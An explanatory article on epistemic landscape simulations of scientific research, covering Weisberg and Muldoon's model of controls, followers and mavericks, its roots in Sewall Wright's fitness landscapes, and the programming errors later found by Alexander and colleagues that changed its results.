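# Epistemic landscape models of mavericks, followers and research strategy

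## What is an epistemic landscape?

An epistemic landscape is a map of the possible ways of researching one scientific topic. Each point is one approach, and its height represents the scientific importance of what that approach would uncover. Philosophers of science use these maps in computer simulations. They scatter simulated scientists over the map, give each a rule for moving, and observe how well the group finds the high points. Weisberg and Muldoon introduced the method in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). In *Argumentative Landscapes* (2020), Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski count Weisberg and Muldoon's model among the best known in social epistemology, the study of how groups of people come to know things.

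Simulations of this kind are agent-based models. The modeler writes rules for many individuals, called agents, lets them interact with each other and their surroundings, and observes what the group does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation. Philosophers of science took it up in the late 2000s because they had a similar question about how individual scientists' choices affect whether their community learns. A choice that is sensible for each scientist can be bad for the community. For example, if everyone pursues the line of work that looks best today, no one is exploring alternatives when it stops producing results. Equations can handle this when the scientists are all alike, but a simulation is usually easier when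 they differ in their habits and react to each other's results.

### Why treat research as a search

*New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) describes an early-career psychologist who wants to know how children come to understand pretense. Another lab has already worked out the basic milestones of spontaneous pretend play, but that narrows her options only slightly. A reasonable first move is to repeat the earlier study or run a similar one, then make small changes and see whether the results matter. For example, she could study other ages, compare children playing alone with children playing in groups, or swap the props. She knows what she has tried and how it went, and some of what her colleagues have tried, but she cannot know how an untried study will turn out until she runs it.

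Weisberg likens this to foraging, a break with earlier work. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had used equations to show that scientists who seek credit can divide themselves among competing projects in a way that benefits the community, provided that each knows every project's prospects and how many colleagues are already working on it. The psychologist, by contrast, knows only about the part of the landscape near her, and she learns more by moving.

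On the map, a small change of method is a short step, and distant methods a scientist doesn't know about are ground she has not yet seen. The map also relies on Weisberg and Muldoon's assumption that promising approaches cluster together, so that a good result is a reason to look nearby. If important results were scattered at random, a success would be no evidence about neighbouring studies, and scientists would have no slope to follow towards better results.

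### Where the picture comes from

The picture is eighty years older than its use in philosophy. Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, presented it in 1932 at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York. As Dietrich and Skipper (2012), in *A Shifting Terrain*, tell the story, Wright had published a long and very mathematical paper on evolution the year before, and the congress wanted something a general biologist could follow. So he drew a contour map. A point on it stood for a combination of genes, neighboring points differed by a small genetic change, and height stood for fitness, meaning how well organisms with those genes survive and reproduce. Natural selection pushes a population uphill. (A French engineer, Armand Janet, had drawn a similar surface in 1895, with the good places at the bottom of valleys; Dietrich and Skipper think that Wright came to the idea independently.)

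Wright's map was hilly because genes interact. *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (Skipper and Dietrich 2012) explains that a gene that helps in one combination is likely to do harm in another, so bad combinations separate the good ones. Wright put the number of possible combinations at around 10<sup>1000</sup> and the number of separate peaks at 10<sup>800</sup>. His main concern was that, with so many peaks, a population that only climbs will stop at the top of the nearest one, however low it is. His answer was that a population divided into small, partly isolated groups could find higher peaks than a uniform one. Chance would carry some groups downhill, selection would then take them up again, perhaps onto a better peak, and their success would spread to the rest.

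Ronald Fisher, another founder of population genetics, questioned Wright's hills in a 1931 letter to him. Fisher argued that adding dimensions to the map should leave fewer stable peaks, and he expected something more like one peak with ridges running along it. Later William Provine, Wright's biographer, objected that the axes had no units and that nobody could construct the surface as drawn. Wright replied that Provine had confused a metaphor with a mathematical model. Someone who uses the landscape only to explain an idea can make the same defense, but Weisberg and Muldoon cannot, because their simulated scientists move on an actual grid of numbers and their results depend on how those numbers are arranged.

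### Topics, approaches and significance

One landscape covers one *topic*, which Weisberg and Muldoon take to be about as broad as the subject of a specialized conference or an advanced monograph. Psychology would be far too broad. Their examples are young children's ability to engage in pretend play and reason about it, opioid receptors in chemical biology, critical phenomena in statistical physics, and chemical communication between plants.

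An *approach* is one specific way of investigating the topic. It has four parts:

- the research question
- the instruments and techniques for gathering data
- the methods for analyzing the data
- the background theories for interpreting the data

Weisberg and Muldoon define approaches narrowly. Two labs that both watch children play with toy telephones have different approaches if they recruit the children differently, or if they run identical studies but interpret the results using different theories of child development.

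Height on the map is *epistemic significance*, the scientific importance of the truths that an approach yields. Money and practical usefulness do not count. Truth alone is not enough, because every null result in every laboratory is a truth about the world and most of them interest nobody, a point Weisberg and Muldoon take from Kitcher. They take no position on whether importance comes from the world, from the aims of a science, or from social and political forces. They require only that people working on the topic would rank results in roughly the same way, which they admit is an idealization in most real cases.

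A realistic map would need many dimensions. For research on HIV drugs, one axis might be the drug, another the treatment schedule, and a third the method of assessing patients. Weisberg and Muldoon use two axes for the approach and one for significance, and they divide the map into square *patches*, each representing one approach. Their grid has 10,201 patches (101 by 101), and its opposite edges join, so a scientist who leaves one side re-enters on the other. The map has two smooth hills. The rest, about four-fifths of it, has zero significance, and Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) call it the desert in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*.

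### Agents, neighborhoods and peaks

An *agent* is a simulated scientist or research group. Its position on the map represents its current approach. It also has some memory of where it has been and a rule for choosing its next step, which it applies once in each cycle of the simulation. Weisberg and Muldoon tried three types of agent. Controls ignore their colleagues, followers favor approaches others have already tried, and mavericks avoid those approaches. An agent that visits a patch learns what that approach yields. In their model, a visit uses no resources and the agent always learns the correct result.

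Followers and mavericks look only at the *Moore neighborhood*, the eight patches surrounding their own. Distance on the map is not geographic, so labs on different continents can occupy adjoining patches. An agent learns whether anyone has visited each neighboring patch and, if so, how significant the results were. Weisberg and Muldoon compare this record to publications.

A *peak* is a patch with no higher patch beside it. The highest point of the whole map is the global peak, and any other peak is merely local. A *rugged* landscape has many local peaks, and they come about in research much as they did in Wright's biology, through parts that work well only in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching two-year-olds at free play yields results of significance 5. A controlled experiment on two-year-olds yields 3, because they wander off. Watching five-year-olds at free play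 yields 4, because it tells psychologists little that parents did not know. But a controlled experiment on five-year-olds yields 9. A researcher who changes one thing at a time, and keeps only the changes that help, stays at 5 for good. (With diagonal steps allowed, as in a Moore neighborhood, the dip has to be wider than one patch before it traps anybody, but the trap is the same.)

Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape has two smooth hills, so a climber can end up on the lower summit but can't get stuck on small bumps. They chose this landscape for clarity and said that more rugged ones would be worth exploring. Alexander and colleagues judge that real research landscapes are much more rugged, though they grant that the shape of these landscapes is mostly unknown.

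### Races and topics that accumulate

Landscape models suit some kinds of research better than others. Weisberg and Muldoon begin by setting aside races to a single answer, such as the structure of DNA, the synthesis of the cancer drug Taxol or the sequence of the human genome. In a race, the community wants the answer as soon as possible. Once Watson and Crick had the double helix, finding it again was useful mainly as a check. Kitcher's and Strevens's models fit this case well, because there is one prize and the question is how to divide researchers among the routes to it.

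On other topics, findings accumulate, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's example, which also concerns DNA. One group of chemists made new, artificial building blocks that work like the natural bases of DNA. A second group built them into a strand, which it named xDNA. A third used computation to study how stable the new molecules were and how their electrons behaved. The projects were independent, but each used earlier work, and none completed the work on the topic. Weisberg and Muldoon built their landscape for topics like this. They believe that most scientific progress happens this way, which is plausible, but they offer this as an impression and don't count cases.

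### Two meanings of "division of cognitive labor"

Philosophers call the way a scientific community splits up its work the division of cognitive labor. The phrase is ambiguous. Aydinonat and colleagues report one critic's complaint that models in this area show a "fundamental lack of clarity about the exact object which is divided". Alexander and colleagues propose resolving the ambiguity by distinguishing *epistemic coordination* from *cognitive diversity*.

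Coordination means that scientists work on different approaches, so they stand on different patches of the map. Diversity means that they choose their approaches by different strategies. For example, one scientist takes up a method because it is fashionable, and another because nobody has tried it.

Diversity and coordination can each occur without the other. If everyone in a community follows the rule "go where nobody has been", its members will spread out widely, so coordination is high, but there is no diversity because they all decide in the same way. The scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models also coordinate without diversity, since they weigh up projects by the same method and end up on different ones. A community that is half followers and half independent climbers is diverse, but if they all start at the foot of the same hill, they may well finish on the same patch, with almost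 no coordination.

A model can show the value of coordination without showing the value of diversity, and vice versa. A simulation in which scientists who spread out outperform those who cluster together is evidence for coordination. Evidence for diversity requires a mixed community that outperforms communities of the same size in which everyone uses a single good strategy. It is not enough that performance rises when newcomers with a different strategy join, because the newcomers may simply be better searchers, in which case a community made up entirely of them would do better still. Weisberg and Muldoon claim both that scientists should take account of what others are doing and that a mixture of strategies is best, and these claims need separate support.

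### Measuring how well a community does

Researchers in this field mostly score a simulated community in two ways. One is *epistemic success*, which is whether, and how fast, the community finds the peaks. On the two-hill map, the community succeeds once each peak has been reached by at least one agent. Some communities never find both peaks because all their members settle on the same hill, so modelers set a time limit and report the share of runs that succeeded and how long those runs took.

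*Epistemic progress* is the share of all significant patches that someone in the community has visited:

epistemic progress = significant patches visited ÷ all significant patches

A patch is significant if its height is above zero. On a small map with 40 significant patches, a community that has visited 12 of them has made 30% progress, even if it missed the highest peak. Exploring patches of zero height or revisiting a patch adds nothing. If another community walks straight up to the highest peak and visits only 6 significant patches on the way, its progress is only 15%, even though it has found the best approach.

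Which of the two communities did better depends on the kind of research. In a race, the second wins outright. On a topic where findings accumulate, the first may have contributed more. Weisberg and Muldoon introduced the measure of progress for this reason, pointing out that much important work happens on the slopes. But the measure is crude. It gives a patch barely above zero the same weight as the summit, so a community could visit 39 of the 40 patches, score 97.5%, and still miss the most significant result. Weisberg and Muldoon also measure *total progress*, the number of patches visited whether significant or not. A community can raise this number considerably by visiting patches of no significance.

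## How did Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists search, and what did they report?

Weisberg and Muldoon gave every community of agents the same task on the same map so they could compare the rules the agents followed. They wrote the model in NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based simulations.

### The map and its simplifications

With its opposite edges joined, the 101-by-101 grid forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each of its two hills is a Gaussian, a bell curve in two dimensions:

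f(x, y) = A · exp(−[a(x − x₀)² + b(x − x₀)(y − y₀) + c(y − y₀)²])

Here (x₀, y₀) is the position of the summit, A is its height, and a, b and c determine how steeply the ground falls away from it. The first hill has its summit at (25, 25), with A = 0.75, a = 0.02, b = 0.01 and c = 0.02. The second has its summit at (−5, −5), with A = 0.7 and a = b = c = 0.01, so it is slightly lower than the first but covers roughly twice as much ground.

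Significance jumps from 0 to 50 at the edge of each hill instead of rising gradually. Weisberg and Muldoon included the jump to make the pictures easier to read, and they report that a jump of any size produces the same behavior. A jump to 50 seems inconsistent with summit heights of 0.75 and 0.7, but the scale hardly matters because agents only compare patches to see which is higher. Anyone rebuilding the model also has to decide where the hills end, and about a fifth of the map, or some 2,000 patches, should be on a hill.

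The agents start at random places in the zero-significance area, facing in random directions. Every agent gets a turn in every cycle, so a new approach takes no longer to investigate than a familiar one. Agents never run out of money or get wrong results. A patch keeps its full significance however many agents have visited it, though Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that in real science a thoroughly explored area has little left to offer.

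A visit to a patch can represent running an experiment, reading the literature or talking to a colleague. These activities are equivalent in the model because research uses no resources. This helps mavericks, because they need no more resources to try something new than a follower needs to read about something old. In a footnote, Weisberg and Muldoon distinguish exploration, which is finding out which approaches are worthwhile, from exploitation, which is investing in an approach to produce its results. Their model covers only exploration.

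### The three rules

Controls follow a rule called "hill climbing with experimentation". In each cycle, a control does the following:

1. It moves forward one patch.
2. It compares the new patch with the one it came from.
   - If the new patch is higher, it moves forward one more patch.
   - If the two are equal, there is a 2% chance that it turns in a random direction and moves one patch. Otherwise it does not move.
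   - If the new patch is lower, it goes back, picks a new random direction and returns to step 1.

A control responds only to the heights of its current and previous patches, and not to other agents, even one on the same patch. Once it reaches the edge of a hill, it will eventually get to the top. An occasional random turn keeps it from getting stuck in the desert but is too weak to move it off a summit. Alexander and colleagues point out that the rule is ambiguously worded. On one reading, a control in the desert walks in a straight line and occasionally changes direction, because step 1 moves it forward in every cycle.

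Followers look at the eight patches around them:

1. If nobody has visited any of the eight, the follower moves to one of them at random.
2. If somebody has, and a visited patch is higher than the follower's own, it moves to the highest of these, choosing at random if there is a tie.
3. If no visited patch is higher, it moves to an unvisited one. If there are none left, it stops.

Mavericks look at the same eight patches, but first they check their own progress:

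1. If the maverick's current patch is lower than its previous one, it goes back and picks a new random direction.
2. Otherwise it moves to an unvisited neighboring patch, choosing at random if there are several.
3. If others have visited all eight, or it has done so itself, it moves to a higher one. If none is higher, it stops.

Mavericks are good climbers. If a maverick steps downhill, it goes back and then tries a different patch, because the lower one now counts as visited. It repeats this with the untried patches around it until it finds one at least as high as the patch it started from.

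Read literally, the follower and maverick rules lead to the same behavior in the desert, where every patch has zero significance. A follower there never finds a visited neighbor more significant than its own patch, so it moves to an unvisited one, just as a maverick would. The two should behave differently only on or beside a hill, where a follower will move to a more significant patch that someone has already visited, while a maverick looks for an unvisited one. Followers should therefore reach the hills about as easily as mavericks do.

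### Communities of a single type

Weisberg and Muldoon first ran the model 100 times with ten controls, restarting the random number generator between runs. They stopped each run once the community had found both summits, or after 50,000 cycles. The controls found both summits in 95 runs. They report that in the other five, all ten agents had settled on the same hill.

With ten controls, the successful runs took 6,075 cycles on average, ranging from 553 to 43,004. The median was 2,553, and 60% of the runs finished within 4,000 cycles, so a minority of very slow runs pulled the average up. How quickly ten controls succeed depends mostly on luck. With 20 controls, the community found both summits in every run, and the median time halved. Beyond about 30 agents, adding controls made little difference to the speed, but epistemic progress kept rising in proportion to the number of controls.

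Followers did far worse. Weisberg and Muldoon gave them only 1,000 cycles per run, because trial runs had shown that they settle down early. In 100 runs, communities of ten followers never found both summits, and they found one in only 3% of runs. Communities of 200 followers found one summit 60% of the time and both 12% of the time. When followers found both, they took only 56 cycles on average, so Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that some agents in those runs must have started next to the hills.

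The paths of 300 followers showed where their search was failing. Those that started near a hill followed each other up it, although some ran into each other on the way and circled on the slope without reaching the top. Most of the others started far from the hills and never got near them. A lone follower retraced its own trail, while followers in a group circled around each other's trails.

The published rule should not produce this behavior. A follower in the desert has no reason to return to a visited patch of zero significance, because that patch is no better than the one it is on. Alexander and colleagues later traced the mismatch to an error in the program, and they found another error in the code for the controls. The reported figures for followers and controls therefore come from a program that differed slightly from the published model.

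Groups of ten mavericks found both summits 99% of the time, and groups of twenty always did. Ten mavericks needed 80 cycles on average, 100 needed 37, and 200 needed 33. Weisberg and Muldoon suggest thinking of a cycle as a day of research, which would make the 50,000-cycle limit almost 137 years. Ten controls would then need more than 16 years on average, and ten mavericks would need less than three months.

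The table sets these results beside the epistemic progress of communities of 400. The time allowed differs from one strategy to another.

| Strategy | Runs in which 10 agents found both summits | Average time in those runs | Epistemic progress of 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% (limit of 50,000 cycles) | 6,075 cycles | 0.24 after 500 cycles; 0.69 after 10,000 |
| Followers | 0% (limit of 1,000 cycles) | none succeeded | 0.17 after 1,000 cycles |
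| Mavericks | 99% | 80 cycles | 0.90 after 200 cycles |

Mavericks made the most progress even though they had the least time, and 400 controls made more progress than 400 followers in half as many cycles, so the unequal times don't explain the ranking.

A small group of mavericks can find the summits but miss most of the significant patches. Ten mavericks had visited only 10% of these patches after 200 cycles and 12% after 500. Weisberg and Muldoon attribute this to mavericks climbing so well that they reach a summit quickly and stop there, leaving most of the slopes unexplored. A community of 100 mavericks visited 55% in 200 cycles. Ten mavericks would therefore be plenty for finding one answer quickly, but a topic on which findings accumulate would need many more.

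Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that scientists benefit from taking account of each other's work if they do it in the right way. Controls ignore their colleagues' work, followers copy it and do badly, and mavericks avoid repeating it and do well. But in the smallest communities, colleagues can't have contributed much to the mavericks' success. Ten agents walking for 80 cycles can visit at most 800 of the 10,201 patches, so they seldom cross each other's paths, and a maverick is probably avoiding mostly its own trail. A control keeps a record of only its previous patch, so some of the mavericks' advantage over controls may come from better memory. In a community of 400, the agents are much closer together, so avoiding each other's patches matters more.

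Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rebuilt the model in another programming language, FreePascal. The controls in their version differed slightly because they could inspect all eight neighboring patches before moving. Mavericks again ranked first and followers last, and 400 mavericks visited almost 80% of the significant patches in 200 cycles. This makes it unlikely that a fault in NetLogo itself produced the original results. It cannot show that the original program matched the published rules, because Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto took their follower rule from the original code. Weisberg also reports that he and his students varied the number, size and position of the hills on the map and found no important change in how controls performed.

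### Adding mavericks to a community of followers

A real scientific community is unlikely to consist of one type of scientist, so Weisberg and Muldoon also mixed the types. They first added a single maverick to 400 followers and ran the model for 1,000 cycles. Epistemic progress rose by 0.02 on average, or about 40 significant patches, and the number of patches visited, significant or not, rose by 232. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Adding one more follower instead made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.144).

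The experiment shows that adding a maverick contributes more than adding another follower. But Weisberg and Muldoon counted the patches visited by the whole community. A maverick can visit a new patch in almost every cycle until it reaches a summit, so it could have visited the 232 extra patches by itself.

Weisberg and Muldoon then added between 10 and 50 mavericks to communities of 10 to 400 followers, and measured progress after 500 cycles. Adding ten mavericks raised the progress of 100 followers from 0.07 to 0.15 and that of 400 followers from 0.17 to 0.28. They call these increases of 214% and 165%, but they divided the new figure by the old one without subtracting 100%. The correct increases, about 114% and 65%, are still large for ten extra scientists.

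Weisberg and Muldoon infer from these figures that mavericks "stimulate" followers, helping them discover more by freeing those that are stuck and leading them to better patches. They argue that if the mavericks made all the extra discoveries themselves, ten of them should add about the same amount to any community of followers. They might add slightly less to a large one, where followers would already have visited more of the patches. Instead, the ten mavericks added more to the larger community, 0.11 with 400 followers compared with 0.08 with 100.

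Their results for mavericks alone cast doubt on this. Ten mavericks without followers reached 0.12 after 500 cycles, more than they added to either mixed community. If mavericks visit 12% of the significant patches whatever the followers do, and the two groups' patches overlap only by chance, they should add 0.12 × 0.93, or about 0.11, to a community whose followers have visited 7%. They should add 0.12 × 0.83, or about 0.10, where followers have visited 17%.

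This estimate is rough, since mavericks avoid patches that others have visited. Still, the gain of 0.11 among 400 followers is close to what one would expect if the mavericks had no effect on the followers. The gain of 0.08 among 100 followers is the one that needs explaining, because it is lower than expected. So although the gain grew with the number of followers, as Weisberg and Muldoon say, this isn't good evidence that mavericks stimulate followers. Counting the followers' discoveries separately, as Alexander and colleagues later did, would test this directly.

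In the last experiment, Weisberg and Muldoon held the community at 400 scientists and varied the share of mavericks from none to all. This time they counted every patch visited in 500 cycles, including those in the desert. As the share of mavericks rose from 2% to 10%, the number of patches visited tripled and then quadrupled. At 40% mavericks, the community visited about nine-tenths of the map. Weisberg and Muldoon attribute most of this coverage to the followers, arguing that mavericks soon reach the summits and stop.

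The times Weisberg and Muldoon report for mavericks record when the first one reaches each summit, and the others may keep walking for much longer. Forty mavericks (10% of the community) could visit 4,000 patches in 100 cycles if they never overlapped. Weisberg later described mavericks as "unlocking" approaches that followers would otherwise have avoided. This could well have happened in the program, where followers were stuck, but the published rule leaves little opportunity for it in the desert. A maverick's trail there consists of patches with zero significance, and a follower moves to a visited patch only if it is more significant than its own.

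### Why not a community of mavericks?

In their abstract, Weisberg and Muldoon write that communities of only mavericks "vastly outperform the other strategies", but in the next sentence they call mixtures of mavericks and followers "ideal in many research domains". These claims seem to conflict, because if mavericks do best by themselves, replacing some of them with followers should make the community do worse. Even if mavericks stimulate followers, that shows only that followers do better with mavericks around, not that a community needs followers.

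Weisberg accepted this the following year, writing that communities made up only of mavericks outperform mixed communities of the same size. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also interprets the model as implying that all scientists should explore novel approaches, and she attributes that conclusion to implausible modeling choices.

Weisberg and Muldoon's argument for a mixture depends on an assumption from outside the model, that it costs more to be a maverick. Followers can borrow techniques, equipment and background research from their colleagues, while a maverick has to do more from scratch and takes a greater professional risk. If so, a community with a limited budget might do best with many followers and a few mavericks. Aydinonat and colleagues, who reconstruct the argument step by step, classify the cost difference as an informal assumption that Weisberg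 and Muldoon did not build into either the description of the model or the program. The assumption is plausible, but a difference in cost doesn't by itself favor a mixture. If mavericks cost twice as much and discover five times as much, the community may still do best by spending its whole budget on mavericks.

Weisberg and Muldoon's second reason for having followers is that followers suit what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the everyday work of filling in the details of a framework that scientists already accept. Kuhn compared this work to solving puzzles. Weisberg and Muldoon see followers as searching the whole map, including the desert, in case everyone has missed something significant there. They say mavericks are less suited to long, patient tasks such as measuring a known constant to one more decimal place.

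Patient work on an existing approach may well matter in science, but the model can't show this because one visit to a patch reveals everything that approach has to offer. Followers are also no better than mavericks at searching the corners of the map. According to Weisberg, mavericks also visit more of the whole map per scientist.

Weisberg tested the assumption about cost. He gave a community of 250 scientists a shared pool of resources, from which each follower used one unit per cycle and each maverick used ten. He and his students expected a mixture of mostly followers to make the most progress. With a pool of 75,000 units, a community of followers could work for 300 cycles and a community of mavericks for only 30. Even so, communities made up only of mavericks made more progress than mixed ones in most of the scenarios they tried, probably because followers stop making progress so early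 that extra cycles help them little.

A mixture did better only when the budget was so tight that a community of mavericks could work for only about 25 cycles, and even the best mixture contained many more mavericks than Weisberg had expected. (The smaller of his two budgets, 25,000 units, would fund 250 mavericks for only ten cycles, so one of these figures may be a mistake.) He called the results preliminary, but concluded that higher costs cannot fully explain why real communities contain both types. These simulations used the original follower rule. Aydinonat and colleagues report that a mixed community performs best in a later model by Samuli Pöyhönen, which corrects the error and includes a slight cost for exploring.

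In the body of the paper, Weisberg and Muldoon call their conclusion tentative and say it would be premature to draw quantitative conclusions until someone has checked whether the results hold under more realistic assumptions. They do not say what the best balance of mavericks and followers would be, because the model is not detailed enough to determine it. They also regard a community in which some scientists are always mavericks as equivalent to one in which every scientist behaves like a maverick some of the time. So even if a mixture of strategies is best, a community might not need two types of scientist to get it.

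## Did programming errors produce the maverick results?

Programming errors produced most, but not all, of the mavericks' lead. Weisberg and Muldoon made their program available to other researchers, and when Alexander and colleagues read it, they found that the code for the controls and the followers did not match the published rules. Both errors made those agents much worse at searching, so the mavericks looked better by comparison.

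### A benchmark the controls could not meet

The controls' results look odd even to someone who hasn't read the program. To find out how long a search of this map should take, Alexander and colleagues invented the *foliator*, a simulated scientist that learns nothing. It picks a random direction and walks in a straight line forever, ignoring significance and not stopping at a summit.

This works well because the opposite edges of the map join. An agent heading due east returns to its starting point after 101 steps and then repeats the same row forever. But in almost every direction the slope of the path is irrational, so the path never closes and eventually crosses every patch. The name "foliator" comes from the Kronecker foliation, a covering of a torus with lines like these. Ten foliators found both summits within 50,000 steps in 4,988 of 5,000 runs, taking 1,855 steps on average. Ten controls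 had taken 6,075 steps on average and had failed in 5% of runs.

Alexander and colleagues use the foliator as a minimum standard, since a scientist who pays attention to results should do at least as well as one who ignores them. They don't claim that any real scientist works like a foliator.

They also tried *random walkers*. In the desert, a random walker moves to any of the eight neighboring patches with equal probability, and once it reaches a hill it climbs by the steepest route. For a single walker, the time needed to reach a hill can be calculated exactly. Let k(n, m) be the expected number of steps from patch (n, m). On a hill, k is zero. Anywhere else, the walker takes one step and then has to finish the journey from whichever neighbor it lands on:

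k(n, m) = 1 + ⅛ × (the sum of k over the eight neighboring patches)

Writing this out for the desert and the edges of the hills gives 8,273 equations, which a computer can solve together. A single walker takes 882 steps on average, and a little over 1,600 from the worst starting point. Ten walkers are much quicker because the community can rely on the luckiest one. In simulations, ten walkers found both summits 99% of the time and took 249 steps on average, about 1/24 as many as the controls.

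Random walkers do have one advantage over controls, in that they can tell which way is up, whereas controls have to find out by trial and error. Alexander and colleagues grant this but doubt that it accounts for a 24-fold difference.

### Why the controls stood still

Alexander and colleagues read the published rule to mean that a control in the desert walks in a straight line with occasional random turns. That would make it a foliator that can also climb hills, so it should have been faster than a foliator, not three times slower.

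The program left out the step forward that opens each cycle. A control in the desert compared its patch with the previous one, found them equal and went directly to the instruction for ties, which gave it a 2% chance of moving one patch in a random direction. Otherwise it stayed where it was. Alexander and colleagues call these agents "lethargic random walkers". Because they move in only one cycle out of 50 on average, they should be roughly 50 times slower than agents that always move, which is more than enough to explain the 24-fold gap.

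The mavericks had no such delay, so comparing the two rules by counting cycles was unfair. Ten controls seemed to need 16 years, but they spent nearly all of that time doing nothing.

### How a follower got stuck

The followers' error was a single symbol. According to the published rule, a follower moves to a visited neighboring patch if that patch is *more* significant than its own. In the program, it moved if the patch was *at least as* significant (≥ instead of >). Here is what happened to a follower that started in the desert with nobody nearby:

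1. The follower is on patch A. Nobody has visited any of the eight patches around it, so it picks one at random and moves there. Call this patch B.
2. On B, it checks the surrounding patches again. One of them, A, now counts as visited, because the follower has just been there. A and B both have zero significance. Under the published rule, A is no better than B, so the follower would move on to an unvisited patch. In the program, a tie was good enough, so it went back to A.
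3. On A, the only visited neighbor is B, which is again a tie. The follower returns to B, and it goes back and forth between the two patches for the rest of the run.

The loop occurs as long as other followers start at least three patches away. Ten isolated followers would together visit 20 of the 10,201 patches in 1,000 cycles.

This explains why the few communities of followers that found both summits did so very quickly. Only followers that started right beside a hill and happened to step onto it made progress. Weisberg and Muldoon plotted the paths of 300 followers, and most were short tracks between two adjacent patches. They took this to be a weakness of following, not a fault in the program.

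Both errors took effect when an agent compared two equally significant patches. Such ties are uncommon on the hills, but every comparison is a tie in the desert, where all agents start.

### The results after repair

Alexander and colleagues ran all three types again with the controls and followers behaving as intended. They also corrected an error in the published control rule that would have let a control take two steps per cycle while climbing. Each cell in the table shows the average number of steps to find both summits, counting only successful runs, followed by the epistemic progress after 200 steps. The last row shows the figures Weisberg and Muldoon originally reported for mavericks.

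| Strategy | 10 agents | 100 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, repaired | 107 steps; 19% | 42 steps; 67% | 33 steps; 84% |
| Followers, repaired | 123 steps; 7% | 52 steps; 23% | 43 steps; 29% |
| Mavericks, as rerun by Alexander and colleagues | 121 steps; 8% | 54 steps; 37% | 49 steps; 51% |
| Mavericks, as reported by Weisberg and Muldoon | 80 steps; 10% | 37 steps; 55% | 33 steps; 75% |

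The repaired controls beat the rerun mavericks on both measures at every community size. After the repair, ten controls needed about three and a half months of research days instead of 16 years. With ten agents, only the controls found both summits in every run. Mavericks did so in 75% of runs and followers in 79%. The averages leave out the failed runs, so they overstate how well mavericks and followers performed.

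Controls ignore their colleagues, so these figures count against Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion that scientists search better when they take account of each other's work. After the code was corrected, followers found the peaks about as fast as mavericks, as one would expect from the published rules.

Alexander and colleagues report no error in the maverick rule, yet their mavericks did clearly worse than the original ones. They print code for the controls and followers but not for the mavericks, and they don't discuss the difference. A description by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, who also worked from the original program, suggests a possible explanation. They say that a maverick first checks whether the patches around it are more significant than its own and then whether anyone has visited them. If that is right, the original mavericks could tell how significant an unvisited patch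 was before moving to it, which the published rule doesn't allow. The description is brief, so this explanation is only a guess.

The size of the mavericks' lead does not depend on whether programming errors produced the maverick results. By Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures, 100 mavericks found both summits in 37 steps, compared with 42 for the repaired controls. The mavericks also made less progress (55% compared with 67%). With 200 agents, the two types were equally fast. The original mavericks were clearly faster only in groups of ten, and their advantage there was much smaller than the 76-fold advantage in the 2009 paper. The comparison combines two separately run sets of simulations, so small differences mean little.

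The controls' good performance depends on walking in straight lines. An agent that walks straight covers new ground with every step, while one that turns at random keeps returning to places it has already visited. In research, walking straight would mean changing one's approach in the same direction again and again. A psychologist could do this by studying older and older children, but it is hard to say what "the same direction" would be for someone switching between statistical methods. Alexander and colleagues raise this problem in a footnote, using the example of two genomes that differ in a single base. It makes little sense to ask whether the genomes would be further apart with a different base in that position. The repaired controls may therefore be fast because of a feature of the map that real research topics lack.

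### Counting the followers' discoveries separately

Weisberg and Muldoon's claim that mavericks stimulate followers was based on totals for the whole community. To find out who made the extra discoveries, Alexander and colleagues added between 10 and 50 mavericks to communities of 100 to 400 repaired followers. They ran each combination 100 times, with 1,000 steps per run, and kept separate totals for mavericks and followers.

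By themselves, 100 followers visited 23% of the significant patches. With 50 mavericks present, the followers visited 21%, so the mavericks accounted for the whole increase in the community's progress.

If anything, followers hindered the mavericks. Fifty mavericks visited 19% of the significant patches when there were 100 followers, 15% with 200, 14% with 300 and 12% with 400. Mavericks avoid patches that anyone has visited, so more followers leave them less to explore.

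This shows only that mavericks don't stimulate followers who obey the published rule. They may have stimulated followers in the original program. There, a follower stuck between two desert patches would accept a tie, so if a maverick passed nearby, the follower could step onto its trail and possibly follow it to a hill. Neither Alexander and colleagues nor Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report separate totals for that program. But as Alexander and colleagues point out, followers should not have been stuck. Rescuing agents from a programming error is no reason to want mavericks in a scientific community.

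### Swarms

Alexander and colleagues also wanted to test whether a community could do well if everyone in it used the same strategy. They adapted a rule from biologists' models of fish schools and bird flocks, in which each animal reacts to the position and direction of those around it. A *swarm* scientist follows this rule in each step:

1. If a colleague is too close in front, it swerves away.
2. If nobody is too close but there are colleagues within a certain distance, it turns towards their average direction.
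3. It moves one patch forward.

Swarm agents represent scientists who keep up with journals and conferences, work on something similar but not identical to what others in their area are doing, and join in when many of them change direction. In one version, the *flocking swarm*, agents align with colleagues over a wider area than the one in which they avoid them, so they travel together. In the other, the *repulsing swarm*, the avoidance area is larger, so agents never align and only spread out.

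In each step, a swarm scientist on a hill has a 3% chance in the flocking swarm, and a 1.5% chance in the repulsing one, of guessing the direction of the nearest summit and turning towards it, rather than climbing step by step. It may soon lose that direction by swerving to avoid a colleague or turning to match the others.

Both kinds of swarm found both summits in every run, even with ten agents. At that size they were slower than the other strategies, with the flocking swarm taking 167 steps and the repulsing swarm 151. With 100 agents, the repulsing swarm took 41 steps, faster than mavericks and about the same as repaired controls. The flocking swarm took 64 steps, slower than mavericks and followers. Alexander and colleagues write that swarms outperform mavericks and followers in communities of more than about 30, but at 100 agents this is true only of the repulsing swarm.

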